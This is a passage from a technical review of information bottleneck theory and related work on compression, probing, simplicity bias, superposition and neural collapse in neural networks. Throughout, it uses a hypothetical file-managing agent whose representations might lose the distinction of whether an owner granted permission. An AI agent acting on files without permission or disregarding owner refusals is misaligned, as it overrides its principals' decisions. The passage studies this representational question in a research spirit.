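They used the same account to explain why depth helps. If the time diffusion takes to remove bits grows exponentially with the number of bits, several layers that each remove a few will finish far sooner than one layer that removes them all. In their runs, networks with one hidden layer still predicted poorly after 10,000 epochs, while networks with six had all the relevant information at the output within 400.

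Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that deep networks avoid overfitting largely because of compression. They saw both phases again with a second artificial rule. On MNIST they measured only the gradients, found the change from drift to diffusion, and inferred that compression would accompany it.

### Saturation and the choice of bins

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), the updated version of a 2018 conference paper, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues ran the original code and reproduced the two phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, the more common activation function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. In the ReLU layers, I(X;T) rose throughout training. The result was the same on MNIST, though from a single training run. The tanh network compressed, and the ReLU network did so only in its final layer, where the activation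 function was S-shaped. Softsign, which levels off at both ends more gently than tanh, also gave modest compression, and softplus, a smoothed ReLU, gave none, like ReLU itself.

To explain the difference, Saxe and colleagues reduced the network to a chain of three neurons. The input X is a number drawn from a standard normal distribution. The middle neuron multiplies it by a weight w and applies the activation function, so its activation is h = f(wX), and the investigator sorts h into bins to obtain T. Then

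I(X;T) = H(T) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that h lands in bin i. For tanh, this is the probability that X lies between f⁻¹(bᵢ)/w and f⁻¹(bᵢ₊₁)/w, where bᵢ and bᵢ₊₁ are the edges of the bin.

The table gives the measured information for a tanh neuron, using 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, and for a ReLU neuron, using bins of the same width that continue upwards as far as needed.

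| Weight w | tanh (bits) | ReLU (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

At w = 1 the tanh activations spread almost evenly over the 30 bins, and the measured information is close to its maximum, log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits. At w = 100 the neuron is saturated, and about 99% of inputs land in the two outermost bins, so the bin number indicates little more than the sign of X. A ReLU neuron never saturates for positive inputs. Half the inputs share the lowest bin, and the other half spread over more and more bins as the weight grows.

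A network moves down this table as it trains. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a network with small weights can compute only linear functions. Its weights must grow for it to learn nonlinear functions, and they did in all the networks that Saxe and colleagues trained. The measured information in a tanh layer can therefore rise and then fall without any pressure to discard irrelevant detail.

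In exact arithmetic, the tanh neuron loses no information about X, since different values of X always give different activations. Because X is continuous, the true I(X;h) is infinite in every row of the table. The measured value is finite only because the investigator adds bins or noise that are not part of the network.

Saxe and colleagues showed that the measured information depends heavily on that choice. When they spaced the bins evenly in the neuron's input wX, which packs them tightly near −1 and 1 in the output, the information in the three-neuron model kept rising with the weight. With the same bins in the full tanh network, compression disappeared from most layers. When they made the bins as fine as the computer's arithmetic precision, roughly 2³² levels per neuron, most layers stayed at 12 bits, the full information about the input, throughout training. Only the smallest layers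 near the output lost information, and only very late in training, when saturation had become too strong for the machine's precision.

Adding noise raises a similar difficulty, because the measured information can then differ by a factor of several hundred between networks that compute the same function. Suppose a linear network has one hidden neuron, with a first weight of 10 and a second weight of 0.1. Swapping the weights does not change the function. But if an investigator adds noise of variance 1 to the hidden activation, the standard formula ½·log₂(1 + w²), where w is the first weight, gives 3.3 bits for the original network and 0.007 bits for the swapped one.

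A fall in binned information shows that activations have moved so close together that coarse rounding no longer separates them. A later reader with limited precision would also struggle to separate them, much as a little noise hides permission in the layer A + 0.001·B even though exact arithmetic preserves it. But the fall reflects a change in the geometry of the activations relative to a chosen scale, while the bottleneck theory's claim was about I(X;T) itself.

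### Compression without noise, generalisation without compression

Saxe and colleagues tested whether randomness in the training updates causes compression. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each update from the entire training set and so removes that randomness. Tanh networks trained this way compressed about as much as those trained on random batches, and ReLU networks did not compress with either method. The shift from drift to diffusion appeared in every network they examined, including those that did not compress.

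They also found a gap in the theoretical argument. The diffusion account describes how weights are distributed over many training runs, whereas H(X|T) measures uncertainty about the input to one trained network. Even if the weights were as spread out as possible across runs, the weights from one run would not necessarily make a layer uninformative about its input.

The link between compression and generalisation was also tested in deep linear networks, whose neurons apply no activation function. A "student" network learned to match the noisy outputs of a "teacher" network with random weights. Because the inputs were normally distributed and the amount of added noise was fixed, the information could be calculated exactly, without bins. One student generalised well, while another, which had as many training examples as input units, overfitted badly. Information about the input rose in both,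 so neither compressed it. A tanh network trained on 30% of the patterns from the original task did compress, but it overfitted.

Networks can therefore compress and generalise, do either without the other, or do neither. So compression, measured in this way, is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. It may still help in some networks, the weaker claim that Kawaguchi and colleagues later supported with their bound.

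### Replies from Tishby's side

The dispute began while the 2018 paper was still under review. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount in *Information Bottleneck* that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby responded on the public review site OpenReview, saying that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and giving an example of a ReLU network that went through both phases. Saxe and colleagues then added two other estimators, one that places a small Gaussian around each data point and one that uses distances between nearest neighbours, but still saw no compression in ReLU layers. Noshad and colleagues (2019) later applied their own estimator to the ReLU counterexample and observed both phases.

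Better estimation cannot settle the dispute, because no finite estimate of an infinite quantity can be correct. Each estimator measures the information that would remain under its own assumptions about rounding or noise. Saxe and colleagues point to their linear networks, where they fixed the noise, calculated the information exactly and still found no compression.

The 2017 paper contains a partial answer to the objection that adding noise is arbitrary. Mutual information does not depend on how complicated a function is, since relabelling the inputs leaves it unchanged. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby therefore proposed treating a network's rule as slightly random by reading its sigmoid output as a probability. This gives a reason to include noise in the theory, but it does not determine how much to add to a hidden layer, and the measured curves depend on that amount.

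Tishby's group continued to work on the subject. Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), includes a 2019 manuscript with Painsky and Tishby on compression and generalisation, and a paper with Alemi on infinite ensembles of infinitely wide networks, for which researchers can calculate the information. According to Lorenzen and colleagues, the networks in that study showed no compression phase.

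### Networks in which the information is finite

One way around the measurement problem is to study networks that contain noise. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) describes work by Goldfeld and colleagues (2019), who trained networks with random noise in their layers. I(X;T) is then finite and describes the network as it actually runs. I(X;T) sometimes fell, but it could rise and fall repeatedly during one training run, which does not match a single orderly compression phase.

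Goldfeld's team traced the falls in mutual information to clustering. Activations for inputs with the same label moved close together relative to the distances between labels, until the noise made them hard to tell apart. When the team added a regulariser that keeps the columns of each weight matrix at right angles and equal in length, compression in the tanh networks disappeared. They concluded that binned entropy is a poor estimate of information in a noiseless network but a reasonable measure of clustering. Lorenzen and colleagues object that noisy networks are fundamentally different from the networks people usually train, so the result does not apply directly to those networks.

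ReLU networks can also compress. Gabrié and colleagues (2019) used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics, to estimate entropies in networks trained on synthetic data. Spiridonov and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that compression can occur even with ReLU when the task contains both relevant and irrelevant information. In a review, Geiger lists the study's results on compression as mixed and includes Gabrié and colleagues among those who reject a causal link between compression and generalisation. Chelombiev and colleagues, also covered in the review, saw ReLU networks compress under weight decay, a penalty on large weights that may leave many neurons inactive. The contrast Saxe and colleagues found between tanh and ReLU therefore holds for their standard training set-up, but it can change with the task or the regularisation.

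Another approach is to make the activations discrete. Lorenzen and colleagues returned to the 12-bit task and trained networks whose activations could take only 256 values (8 bits) in every forward pass. Each later layer received the rounded values, so the researchers could calculate the information exactly from all 4,096 inputs. They trained each network for 8,000 epochs and repeated the experiment 50 times.

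The output layer showed fitting followed by compression in every case. In the tanh network, only the last hidden layer compressed, while the information in the others stayed nearly constant and mostly at its maximum. No hidden layer of the ReLU network compressed, and in the last one I(X;T) even rose slightly after about 1,800 epochs. Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that the 2017 results were not artefacts of binning. Their data support a narrower conclusion, since the original experiment showed compression in hidden layers well before the last one. They had hoped to resolve the controversy but acknowledge that they could not, because the answer depends on the network.

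Their experiments at other precisions show a further problem with coarse bins, which ignore some of the fine differences that a network needs to fit the data. At 32 bits, almost no information disappeared between layers. At 4 bits, more layers lost information and the curves looked like those from binning, but the networks also fitted the data worse.

The same happened on MNIST. A ReLU network that narrowed to two neurons showed small compression phases at around 1,500 epochs, but its accuracy reached only about 90%. Wider networks exceeded 95%, and even at 8 bits their hidden layers lost no measurable information about the input. With this many neurons, almost every image produces its own combination of activations, so I(X;T) stays at its maximum regardless of what the network has learned.

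Geiger describes two other studies of discrete networks, which disagree about whether I(X;T) falls during training. Nguyen and Choi used neurons that switch on with a probability that depends on their input, and calculated the information exactly. Both I(X;T) and I(T;Y) grew throughout training, and adding a version of the bottleneck objective to the loss did not produce a phase in which I(X;T) fell. Raj and colleagues used networks whose weights and hidden activations were all +1 or −1, and found that I(T;Y) rose while I(X;T) fell, with no separate compression phase. Mutual information is meaningful to measure in discrete networks, but discreteness evidently does not determine whether I(X;T) falls during training.

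### Twenty sets of results

Geiger's review tabulates twenty entries of experimental work, of which six reported compression, five reported none and nine had mixed results. The entries differ in architecture, data, training method and estimator, so counting them cannot settle the dispute. Geiger stresses that information planes from different estimators are not comparable even though their axes have the same labels, which means many of the apparent contradictions may not be real.

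One of his illustrations shows why. It has 512 inputs divided equally among four classes, and a layer that has gathered each class into its own tight cluster. The measured I(X;T) for this same layer changes with the size of the bins. It is log₂ 512 = 9 bits if the bins are fine enough to separate all the inputs, 2 bits (the information in the label) if each cluster falls in its own bin, and zero if one bin covers all four clusters.

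Measured information can fall only if more inputs come to share a bin, either because all the activations shrink towards one another or because they gather into clusters. Geiger argues that the published curves are mostly compatible with this kind of geometric compression, and that in deterministic networks one can often rule out a fall in I(X;T) itself. Clustering by class could produce both phases reported in 2017, since it raises the measured information about the label and lowers the measured information about the input.

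Layer width also biases the measurement. With large bins, a narrow layer has few possible states, so its measured information is low whatever it computes. Schiemer and Ye built a network in which a 12-neuron layer followed a 2-neuron one. Throughout training, the wider layer appeared to contain more information about the input than the narrow layer before it. The data processing inequality rules this out for true mutual information, so the apparent gain came from the measurement. In the 2017 networks, where each layer was narrower than the last, the same effect would have exaggerated the apparent compression from layer to layer.

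Geiger finds the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across an image, appear to map every image in a dataset to a distinct representation at all stages of training, and networks built from them still classify well. Networks that other researchers have designed to be exactly invertible also classify well. He concludes that a good representation must be sufficient but need not be minimal. A network's good performance therefore gives no reason to think that it has discarded an unrewarded distinction such as permission.

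### A bottleneck computed from inputs and outputs

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, changed the quantity on the horizontal axis. They start from synergy, the information that several features provide only jointly, as A and B do about A⊕B. They argue that functions which combine their inputs synergistically generalise better. In image classifiers of eight depths, they found a correlation of −0.79 between a measure of synergy with noise and the gap between training and test performance.

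Their complexity term is

(1/2N)·Σᵢ [I(X⁻ⁱ;Q) + I(Xⁱ;Q)],

where Xⁱ is one of the N input features, X⁻ⁱ is all the others, and Q is a variable built from the network's outputs and the labels, weighted towards combinations that occur together more often than chance. The term is low when predicting Q requires all the features at once. On this measure, networks with five different activation functions, ReLU among them, showed a compression phase. The ordinary measure showed one only for tanh. Image classifiers with up to 110 layers also compressed on the new measure. The estimates still relied on binning, although Westphal and colleagues report reproducing their results with another estimator.

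This result does not settle the original dispute, because the new term includes no hidden-layer variable. In the permission example with perfect accuracy, Q equals A and the sum is half a bit, whether the hidden layers copy A alone or both A and B. A fall in this term shows that single features predict the output less well than before, but it cannot show whether a representation has discarded permission.

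### Recoverability layer by layer

Studying networks of practical size requires a measure that does not saturate. Spiridonov and colleagues use the share of a layer's input variance that their linear decoder reconstructs, which they call recoverability. They measured it in nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In seven of them, recoverability fell from near 1.0 at the first layer whose filters span more than one pixel to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last such layer. It fell only to 0.66 in MobileNetV2, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79.

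How tightly a layer compresses its input predicted recoverability more reliably than the layer's depth did. Spiridonov and colleagues define effective compression as the number of directions of variation needed to account for 98% of the variance in the input, divided by the number of output channels. Its rank correlation with recoverability ranged from −0.55 to −0.91 across the networks with enough layers to analyse. For depth, the correlation was only −0.28 in ResNet50 and −0.18 in MobileNetV2, where wide and narrow layers alternate.

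Four layers of ResNet50 have identical shapes, but their recoverabilities are 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. Their effective compression ratios are 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, so the layer that keeps the most is the one whose input varies in the fewest directions. Much of the loss with depth therefore comes from fitting varied inputs through a limited number of channels, which an untrained layer must also do.

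The effect of a layer's trained weights varies by architecture and type of layer. In SqueezeNet, trained layers that reduce the number of channels kept more of their input than random ones, by 0.167 on average, while trained layers with larger filters kept 0.130 less than random ones. In DenseNet121, trained layers that reduce the number of channels kept less than random ones, and those with larger filters kept more.

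To find out why, Spiridonov and colleagues copied properties of the trained weights onto random weights, one at a time. Copying the trained weights' input and output directions (their singular vectors) raised recoverability in 11 of 13 networks. Copying how strongly the weights amplify each direction lowered it in all 13, as did copying how often each channel is active. In ResNet50 these effects were +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022, while the overall difference between trained and random weights was only −0.003, so a net change close to zero can result from opposing effects of training.

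These figures describe one layer at a time, so a recoverability of 0.3 in the last layer does not mean that 30% of the photograph survives there. In networks with connections that skip layers, information that one layer loses may still reach later layers by another route. The measure counts variance, so a feature that accounts for very little of it hardly affects the score, and a layer could have a recoverability of 0.99 even if it had lost the information about permission.

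### What a total leaves out

I(X;T) has the same weakness even when researchers can calculate it exactly. It measures information about the whole input, so it can move in the opposite direction from information about one feature. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network with 70 irrelevant inputs and found that a layer's information about those inputs eventually fell, although its total information did not.

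Suppose the file-managing agent's input has a third independent bit, C, which records whether the file is a document or a picture. Early in training, one layer contains only B, the permission bit. Later it contains A and C instead, so its information about the input rises from 1 bit to 2 even though it has lost B. A second layer starts with all three bits and ends with A and B, so its information about the input falls from 3 bits to 2 while it keeps the permission bit. Both layers finish at the same point on the information plane, (2, 1).

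## Experiments that plant irrelevant features in the data

Measuring total information can't show whether a network has lost one particular distinction, so some researchers build datasets in which they control the role of every feature. They might generate images in which shape determines the label and colour varies independently of it, then use a probe to measure how much information about colour remains. This kind of control is rarely possible with photographs. For example, nobody knows exactly how colour and texture relate to the labels in ImageNet, so a network that keeps information about colour may be keeping something useful.

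### Seventy inputs of pure noise

In the experiment by Saxe and colleagues with 70 irrelevant inputs, a linear student again learned to match a teacher. The teacher gave those 70 of its 100 inputs a weight of zero, so only the other 30 affected its output.

The student's information about the 30 relevant inputs rose during training. Its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first, then fell while the student was still fitting the relevant ones. A network can therefore lose information about irrelevant inputs without losing total information, and without the separate second phase that the 2017 theory described.

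A fall of this kind does not prove that the network weakened its connections to the irrelevant inputs. Suppose a hidden neuron computes a·R + b·N, where R is relevant, N is irrelevant and both are standard normal. With added noise of variance 1, the neuron's information about N is

½·log₂(1 + b²/(a² + 1)).

If b stays at 1 while a grows from 0 to 3, the information about N falls from 0.5 to 0.07 bits, and the total information rises from 0.5 to 1.7 bits. The weight on N stays the same, but the stronger relevant signal makes N harder to detect. If another neuron carried R alone, a probe could subtract R and recover most of N.

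### Letters and coloured shapes

Hermann and Lampinen ran the most direct test on image networks. Their Navon dataset contains 3,250 images of large letters built from small ones, with the large letter as the "shape" and the small letter as the "texture". Each image in their Trifeature dataset shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, with 100 versions of each combination.

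AlexNet and ResNet-50, a deeper network with connections that skip layers, were each trained to name one feature while the others varied independently. The validation images contained values of the irrelevant features that were missing from training, so a network trained to name colours was tested on unfamiliar shapes. Linear probes for every feature were then trained on the upper layers of both the trained networks and untrained copies.

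In the untrained networks, colour was the easiest Trifeature property to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Training made the target feature easier to decode, unless probes already decoded it perfectly. It made the irrelevant features harder to decode, but probes still decoded them above chance. In AlexNet, decoding accuracy for irrelevant features was highest at the last convolutional layer and fell through the fully connected layers.

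Depth explains part of that decline, because accuracy also fell from layer to layer in the untrained AlexNet. Width may also explain some of it. Hermann and Lampinen narrowed AlexNet's fully connected hidden layers to 95 units for the Navon task and 29 for Trifeature, and left the effect of width an open question.

Hermann and Lampinen asked whether networks suppress irrelevant information or just ignore it, and these results support an answer in between. They also compared the networks' whole representations by checking which pairs of images produced similar activations. By this measure, a trained network was more similar to an untrained one than to a network trained on a different feature, which suggests that much of the initial structure survives training.

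In some networks, training adds almost nothing to what probes can recover. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a molecule-generating network for several chemical properties, using 32,054 molecules. The score for drug-likeness was 0.586 in the trained network and 0.581 in an untrained copy. For every property, the untrained score was within 0.036 of the trained one.

### When two features predict the same label

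Hermann and Lampinen also made features redundant. In one training set each shape always had its own colour, and in another each shape always had its own texture, so a network could predict the label from either feature. They trained and tested the probes on images in which the features varied independently, so they could measure each feature separately.

In both architectures, one feature of each pair was easier to decode after training, and it was always the one that was easier to decode from an untrained network. When shape and colour coincided, colour could be decoded from AlexNet almost perfectly, and shape much less accurately. Shape was harder to decode from two of AlexNet's layers than before training, even though it predicted every label. When shape and texture coincided, shape was easier to decode, and texture was harder to decode from the last convolutional layer than before training.

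If permission coincides with what the task requires throughout training, a network may therefore end up with less readable information about permission than it started with. Even a feature that correlates perfectly with the reward can become less readable, because the network can use another feature that predicts the reward equally well.

In further experiments, one feature determined the label and a second matched it with a probability between 0.1 (no correlation) and 0.9, so the second added no information about the label once the first was known. Training still suppressed the second feature by roughly the same amount over most of this range. The feature became slightly easier to decode than in the untrained network only when the probability was 0.9.

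### Easy features that displace better ones

In the experiments so far, the network could predict the label perfectly without the suppressed feature. Hermann and Lampinen used a simpler task to see whether a network would suppress a feature it needed. Each input had 32 bits. An easy feature could be read from the first 16 with a single linear layer. A difficult feature in the other 16 was an exclusive or, like A⊕B, which requires an intermediate step. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one matched it from 50% to 100%.

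When the easy feature was unreliable, the network used the difficult one. But when the easy feature predicted the label with 80% accuracy, the network relied on it more, although the difficult feature was still the better predictor. The easy feature then carried 0.28 bits about the label and the difficult one 0.53 bits. A copy of either feature keeps 1 bit about the input, so a copy of the difficult feature scores better on the bottleneck objective at every positive β. Ordinary training therefore departed from the bottleneck principle by losing relevant information, whereas the usual concern is that it keeps irrelevant information.

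Probes could decode the difficult feature reliably only when the network used it. Probes with a hidden layer did only slightly better than linear ones, so the choice of a linear probe does not explain the loss. The easy feature remained fairly easy to decode even when it did not predict the label. Probes also recovered individual input bits from either half with about 80% accuracy (chance was 50%), even when the feature computed from that half was useless.

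The untrained networks suggest why. Probes read the easy feature in them with about 75% accuracy, but the difficult one only at chance. Random weights pass on simple properties of the input, and training may only partly remove them. A feature that takes several steps to compute is not readable at the start, and training may never make it readable if the task does not need it. Whether an agent has permission to do something may often be such a feature. For example, an agent might have to combine an owner's request, a later correction and a general rule to work out whether it may touch a file, and it could retain all three without computing the answer.

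*Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a network that models a simulated environment. The researchers added a loss term, weighted by λ, that trained the network to make chosen features of the environment linearly readable. Features not included in this term became easier to decode than in an untrained network only when λ was 64. Without the term, they were no easier to decode from the trained network than from random weights.

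Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found a more extreme effect in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They defined a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the two labels using that feature alone. Their main synthetic dataset had 50 features, each of which was enough on its own to predict every label. One feature needed a boundary with only one piece. In each of the other 49, the labels alternated across five bands, so the boundary needed four pieces.

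Replacing a feature's values with random ones unrelated to the label tests whether a network used that feature. Randomising the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while randomising all the complex ones together had almost no effect on the network's performance or confidence. This remained true with 249 complex features and one simple one. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the data lacked the simple one.

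The same happened with images that had a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks classified these images by the digit alone. One of the four, GoogLeNet, told the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the same pictures without the digits.

Shah and colleagues then changed the data so that the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, and gave the complex features seven bands each. Any one of the complex features could still predict every label. Six fully connected networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers randomised the simple feature. The networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training data, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions.

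These tests measure whether a network uses a feature, not whether its hidden layers represent it. Shah and colleagues proved that, in networks with one hidden layer, training greatly increases the weights on a simple feature, while the weights on a more complex, three-band feature stay close to their small initial values. The hidden layer therefore still represents the three-band feature about as strongly as it did at the start of training, but much more weakly than the simple feature.

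### Features that are learned but barely visible

A feature can be faint even when a network has learned it perfectly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several independent features through separate outputs. Every feature was therefore rewarded, and in most of the experiments the networks reported each one with more than 95% accuracy on new data. The researchers then measured how much of the variance in a layer's activations each feature explained:

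R² = 1 − E‖T − T̂‖² / E‖T‖²,

where T is the activations with their mean subtracted and T̂ is the best linear prediction of T from the feature.

One small network learned an easy feature, the value of a single input bit, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other bits was odd. It reached perfect accuracy on both. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment of this type in which the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one about 5%.

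Learning order was one cause of the gap. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, though the easy feature still explained more. The other cause was that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, each of which leaves a different pattern in the activations. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted all patterns in the four relevant bits, the gap disappeared.

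A feature present in 10% of examples also explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, although the network learned both perfectly. If owners rarely refuse, information about permission might therefore explain little of the variance in an agent's representations, even when the agent has learned to obey every refusal.

A feature that accounted for little of the variance in the activations could still control the network's output. The researchers took the average difference between activations with and without a feature and added it to, or subtracted it from, the activations. This could flip the network's output for that feature on every input without changing its output for the other feature. The hard feature required a smaller change. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which the activations varied most, the network still classified the easy feature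 perfectly, but the hard one only at chance. An analysis of only the highest-variance directions can therefore miss a feature that fully controls one of the network's outputs.

The bias toward easy features was common but not universal. In images of single objects, colour was the easiest feature to learn and shape the hardest. Colour explained the most variance in convolutional networks without skip connections, but shape explained the most in ResNets. On images with three objects and yes-or-no labels, ResNets favoured colour and texture over shape.

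### Too few activations for every feature

A network with few activations may have no room for every feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, shows this with a toy model based on earlier work by Elhage and colleagues. The model compresses an input x into a smaller representation and then tries to reconstruct it:

T = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(WᵀT + b).

The loss is Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)², where Iᵢ = 0.9ⁱ is the importance of feature i, so each feature counts for 10% less than the one before. In the main experiment, the model had 32 features and 8 activations, and each feature was zero in 95% of inputs.

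The model represented the 22 most important features well and dropped the other 10 almost completely, rather than representing all 32 a little less accurately. The columns of W for the dropped features shrank to near zero. Eight activations can carry 22 features because few of the features are present at the same time. In this arrangement, called superposition, the model assigns features overlapping directions, which interfere only occasionally.

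The dropped features were still relevant. The most important of them was about a tenth as important as the top feature, and reconstructing it would have lowered the loss. Limited capacity can therefore remove a weakly relevant distinction without any explicit penalty on information. When Bal gave the model as many activations as features and made all features equally important, it represented every feature separately.

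Rare features also took longer to learn. With 20 features, 20 activations and 99% of values set to zero, about 82% of the features still overlapped after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. Overlap measured too early could therefore be due to slow learning rather than a lack of capacity.

Bal notes that his main score for separateness can be perfect for a feature whose column has almost vanished. In one setting with no zeroed inputs, all 160 features count as having their own dimension, although there are only 20 activations. At most 20 directions can be mutually perpendicular in 20 dimensions, so the model must have dropped most of those features.

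The toy model reconstructs its input, so every feature matters at least slightly. It does not show how a classifier with limited capacity would treat a feature that its target never depends on.

### Irrelevant features moved out of the way

A network can also keep an irrelevant feature in a form that barely affects its output. In *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*, Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues (2024) studied networks that play a game in which the correct answer is the direction a central bird points. The birds around it, called flankers, may point another way. They fitted 75 convolutional networks to the responses of 75 human players. Flankers slow people down and cause errors, so information about them helped the networks match the players' responses. The researchers therefore also trained 75 networks of the same design on the correct answers alone.

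In both groups, information about the distracting features increased through the early and middle layers. In the networks fitted to people, probes read flanker direction with over 90% accuracy at the third of six convolutional layers, and accuracy declined only partly after that. In the last two convolutional layers, probes read flanker direction with similar accuracy in the networks trained on correct answers. Those networks retained less information about the arrangement of the birds, which was also irrelevant.

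The direction of the flanking birds is much more complex than a single pixel or input bit, but training still made it easy to decode. This is probably because the same filters detect the direction of any bird, central or flanking. A network may therefore learn a complex irrelevant feature if the task requires a similar computation. For example, an agent that must understand an owner's request might use much of the same computation to extract a refusal.

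In the networks fitted to people, target and flanker information became more geometrically separate in the later layers. Jaffe and colleagues measured this as a fall in the alignment between the directions their probes used for each, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. Networks with higher alignment lost more accuracy when the flankers pointed a different way from the target. These errors were almost unrelated to how easily a probe could read flanker direction.

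The networks trained on correct answers had lower alignment from the third layer on, and misleading flankers did not reduce their accuracy. They were still more confident on average when the flankers agreed with the target, so the irrelevant information still affected their output.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) measures a feature separately in the output and in the internal activations of a toy model that compresses 16 features into 4 activations. The researchers trained 30 such models, then suppressed one feature in the output. They measured how well the feature could still be read using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the encoder frozen, the score at the output fell from 0.795 to 0.540, but the activations and the information in them did not change. When the encoder could also adapt, a nonlinear probe's score for the feature fell from 0.904 to 0.777, still well above chance.

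### Small networks and tidy features

Most of this evidence comes from synthetic data, partly because it is hard to define a feature in real data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier studies used partly artificial datasets because they lacked a general and rigorous definition. They provide one, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. Nobody can yet say how simple permission is as a feature, so we can't use these experiments to predict whether a particular agent would suppress it.

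The planted features are also few and cleanly separated. Hermann and Lampinen trained each network on a single task, using a few thousand images with two or three features. A large model trained on many tasks may need a distinction that is relevant to some tasks and irrelevant to the rest. The experiments show which effects are possible and what can change them, but not how large they are in such a model.

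Linear probes can miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly, which further limits the image results. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. Hermann and Lampinen checked nonlinear probes on their binary task but report only linear ones for images, so part of the suppression they found in the image experiments may be a change from linear to nonlinear encoding.

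Probing a network once may also give an incomplete picture, because representations can keep changing after the network has learned its task. In *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025), a small network learned to report a position on a ring while other inputs supplied only noise. After its answers became nearly perfect, further training changed which positions individual hidden neurons responded to, but the similarities between the representations of different positions stayed stable. Stronger noise in the irrelevant inputs made the hidden representation change faster. A probe fitted to such a network at one point in training could fail later even if the feature is still present.

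## Class clustering in trained classifiers and the detail that survives it

Experiments with planted features test a few distinctions at a time, but the arrangement of a classifier's last-layer activations is relevant to every distinction within a class. If training moved all examples with the same label to a single point, those activations could not separate a permitted request from a refused one with the same label.

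Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that image classifiers approach this state when training continues after they have stopped making errors on the training images. The weights keep changing at that point because the cross-entropy loss also depends on the network's confidence and is still above zero. The study covered three network designs and seven standard image datasets.

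Papyan and colleagues use the term neural collapse for four patterns that emerged together in the last hidden layer and the linear output layer it feeds. The activations of training images with the same label converged to their class mean. Measured from their overall average, the class means became equally long and spread as far apart as possible, so that two means point in opposite directions, three are 120 degrees apart, and with C classes the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1). The output weights for each class lined up with that class's mean, and the network's decisions came to match a rule that picks the class with the nearest mean.

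A simplified model shows why labels alone could produce this clustering. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) describes a line of theory that treats each training example's last-layer activations as free variables, as if the earlier layers could produce any values. If training also penalises large activations, then for fixed output weights the loss plus the penalty is a bowl-shaped function of one example's activations. Its single lowest point depends only on the label, so all examples with that label end up there. A real network has to compute its activations from the image, so it may not reach this point.

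### Measuring the spread within a class

The usual measure, NC1, compares two covariance matrices. Σ_W describes how activations vary around their own class mean, and Σ_B describes how the class means vary around the overall mean. Then

NC1 = (1/C)·Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The symbol † marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ_B along the directions in which the class means differ and ignores all other directions.

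Suppose the file-managing agent's last layer has one activation. When the task requires a move, the activation is 1.1 with permission and 0.9 without. When the task does not require a move, it is −0.9 with permission and −1.1 without. The class means are 1 and −1, the variance within classes is 0.01 and the variance between them is 1, so NC1 = ½·0.01 = 0.005. If the activations lie 0.01 from their class means instead of 0.1, NC1 falls to 0.00005, but in exact arithmetic the activation still determines both whether the task requires a move and whether the agent has permission.

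The activation becomes a function of the label alone only when the shift reaches zero. I(X;T) then drops from 2 bits to 1, which is the information bottleneck optimum for this task. Complete collapse erases every distinction within a class, including those no one has thought of. Training approaches this limit but does not necessarily reach it.

NC1 can be zero even when collapse is incomplete. Suppose the first activation is exactly 1 or −1 according to the task, and a second is 0.1 with permission and −0.1 without. The class means agree on the second activation, so the pseudo-inverse gives it no weight and NC1 is zero, yet a linear probe could read permission perfectly. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) instead divides the total variance within classes by the total variance between them. In this example that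 ratio is 0.01, because it includes the variance of the second activation.

### Ten classes recovered from five labels

To test whether labels alone determine the activations, Yang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes in pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until it fitted the training data. NC1 fell as expected, and five clusters formed. If each cluster had been a single point, even the best decoder would have identified the original class only half the time.

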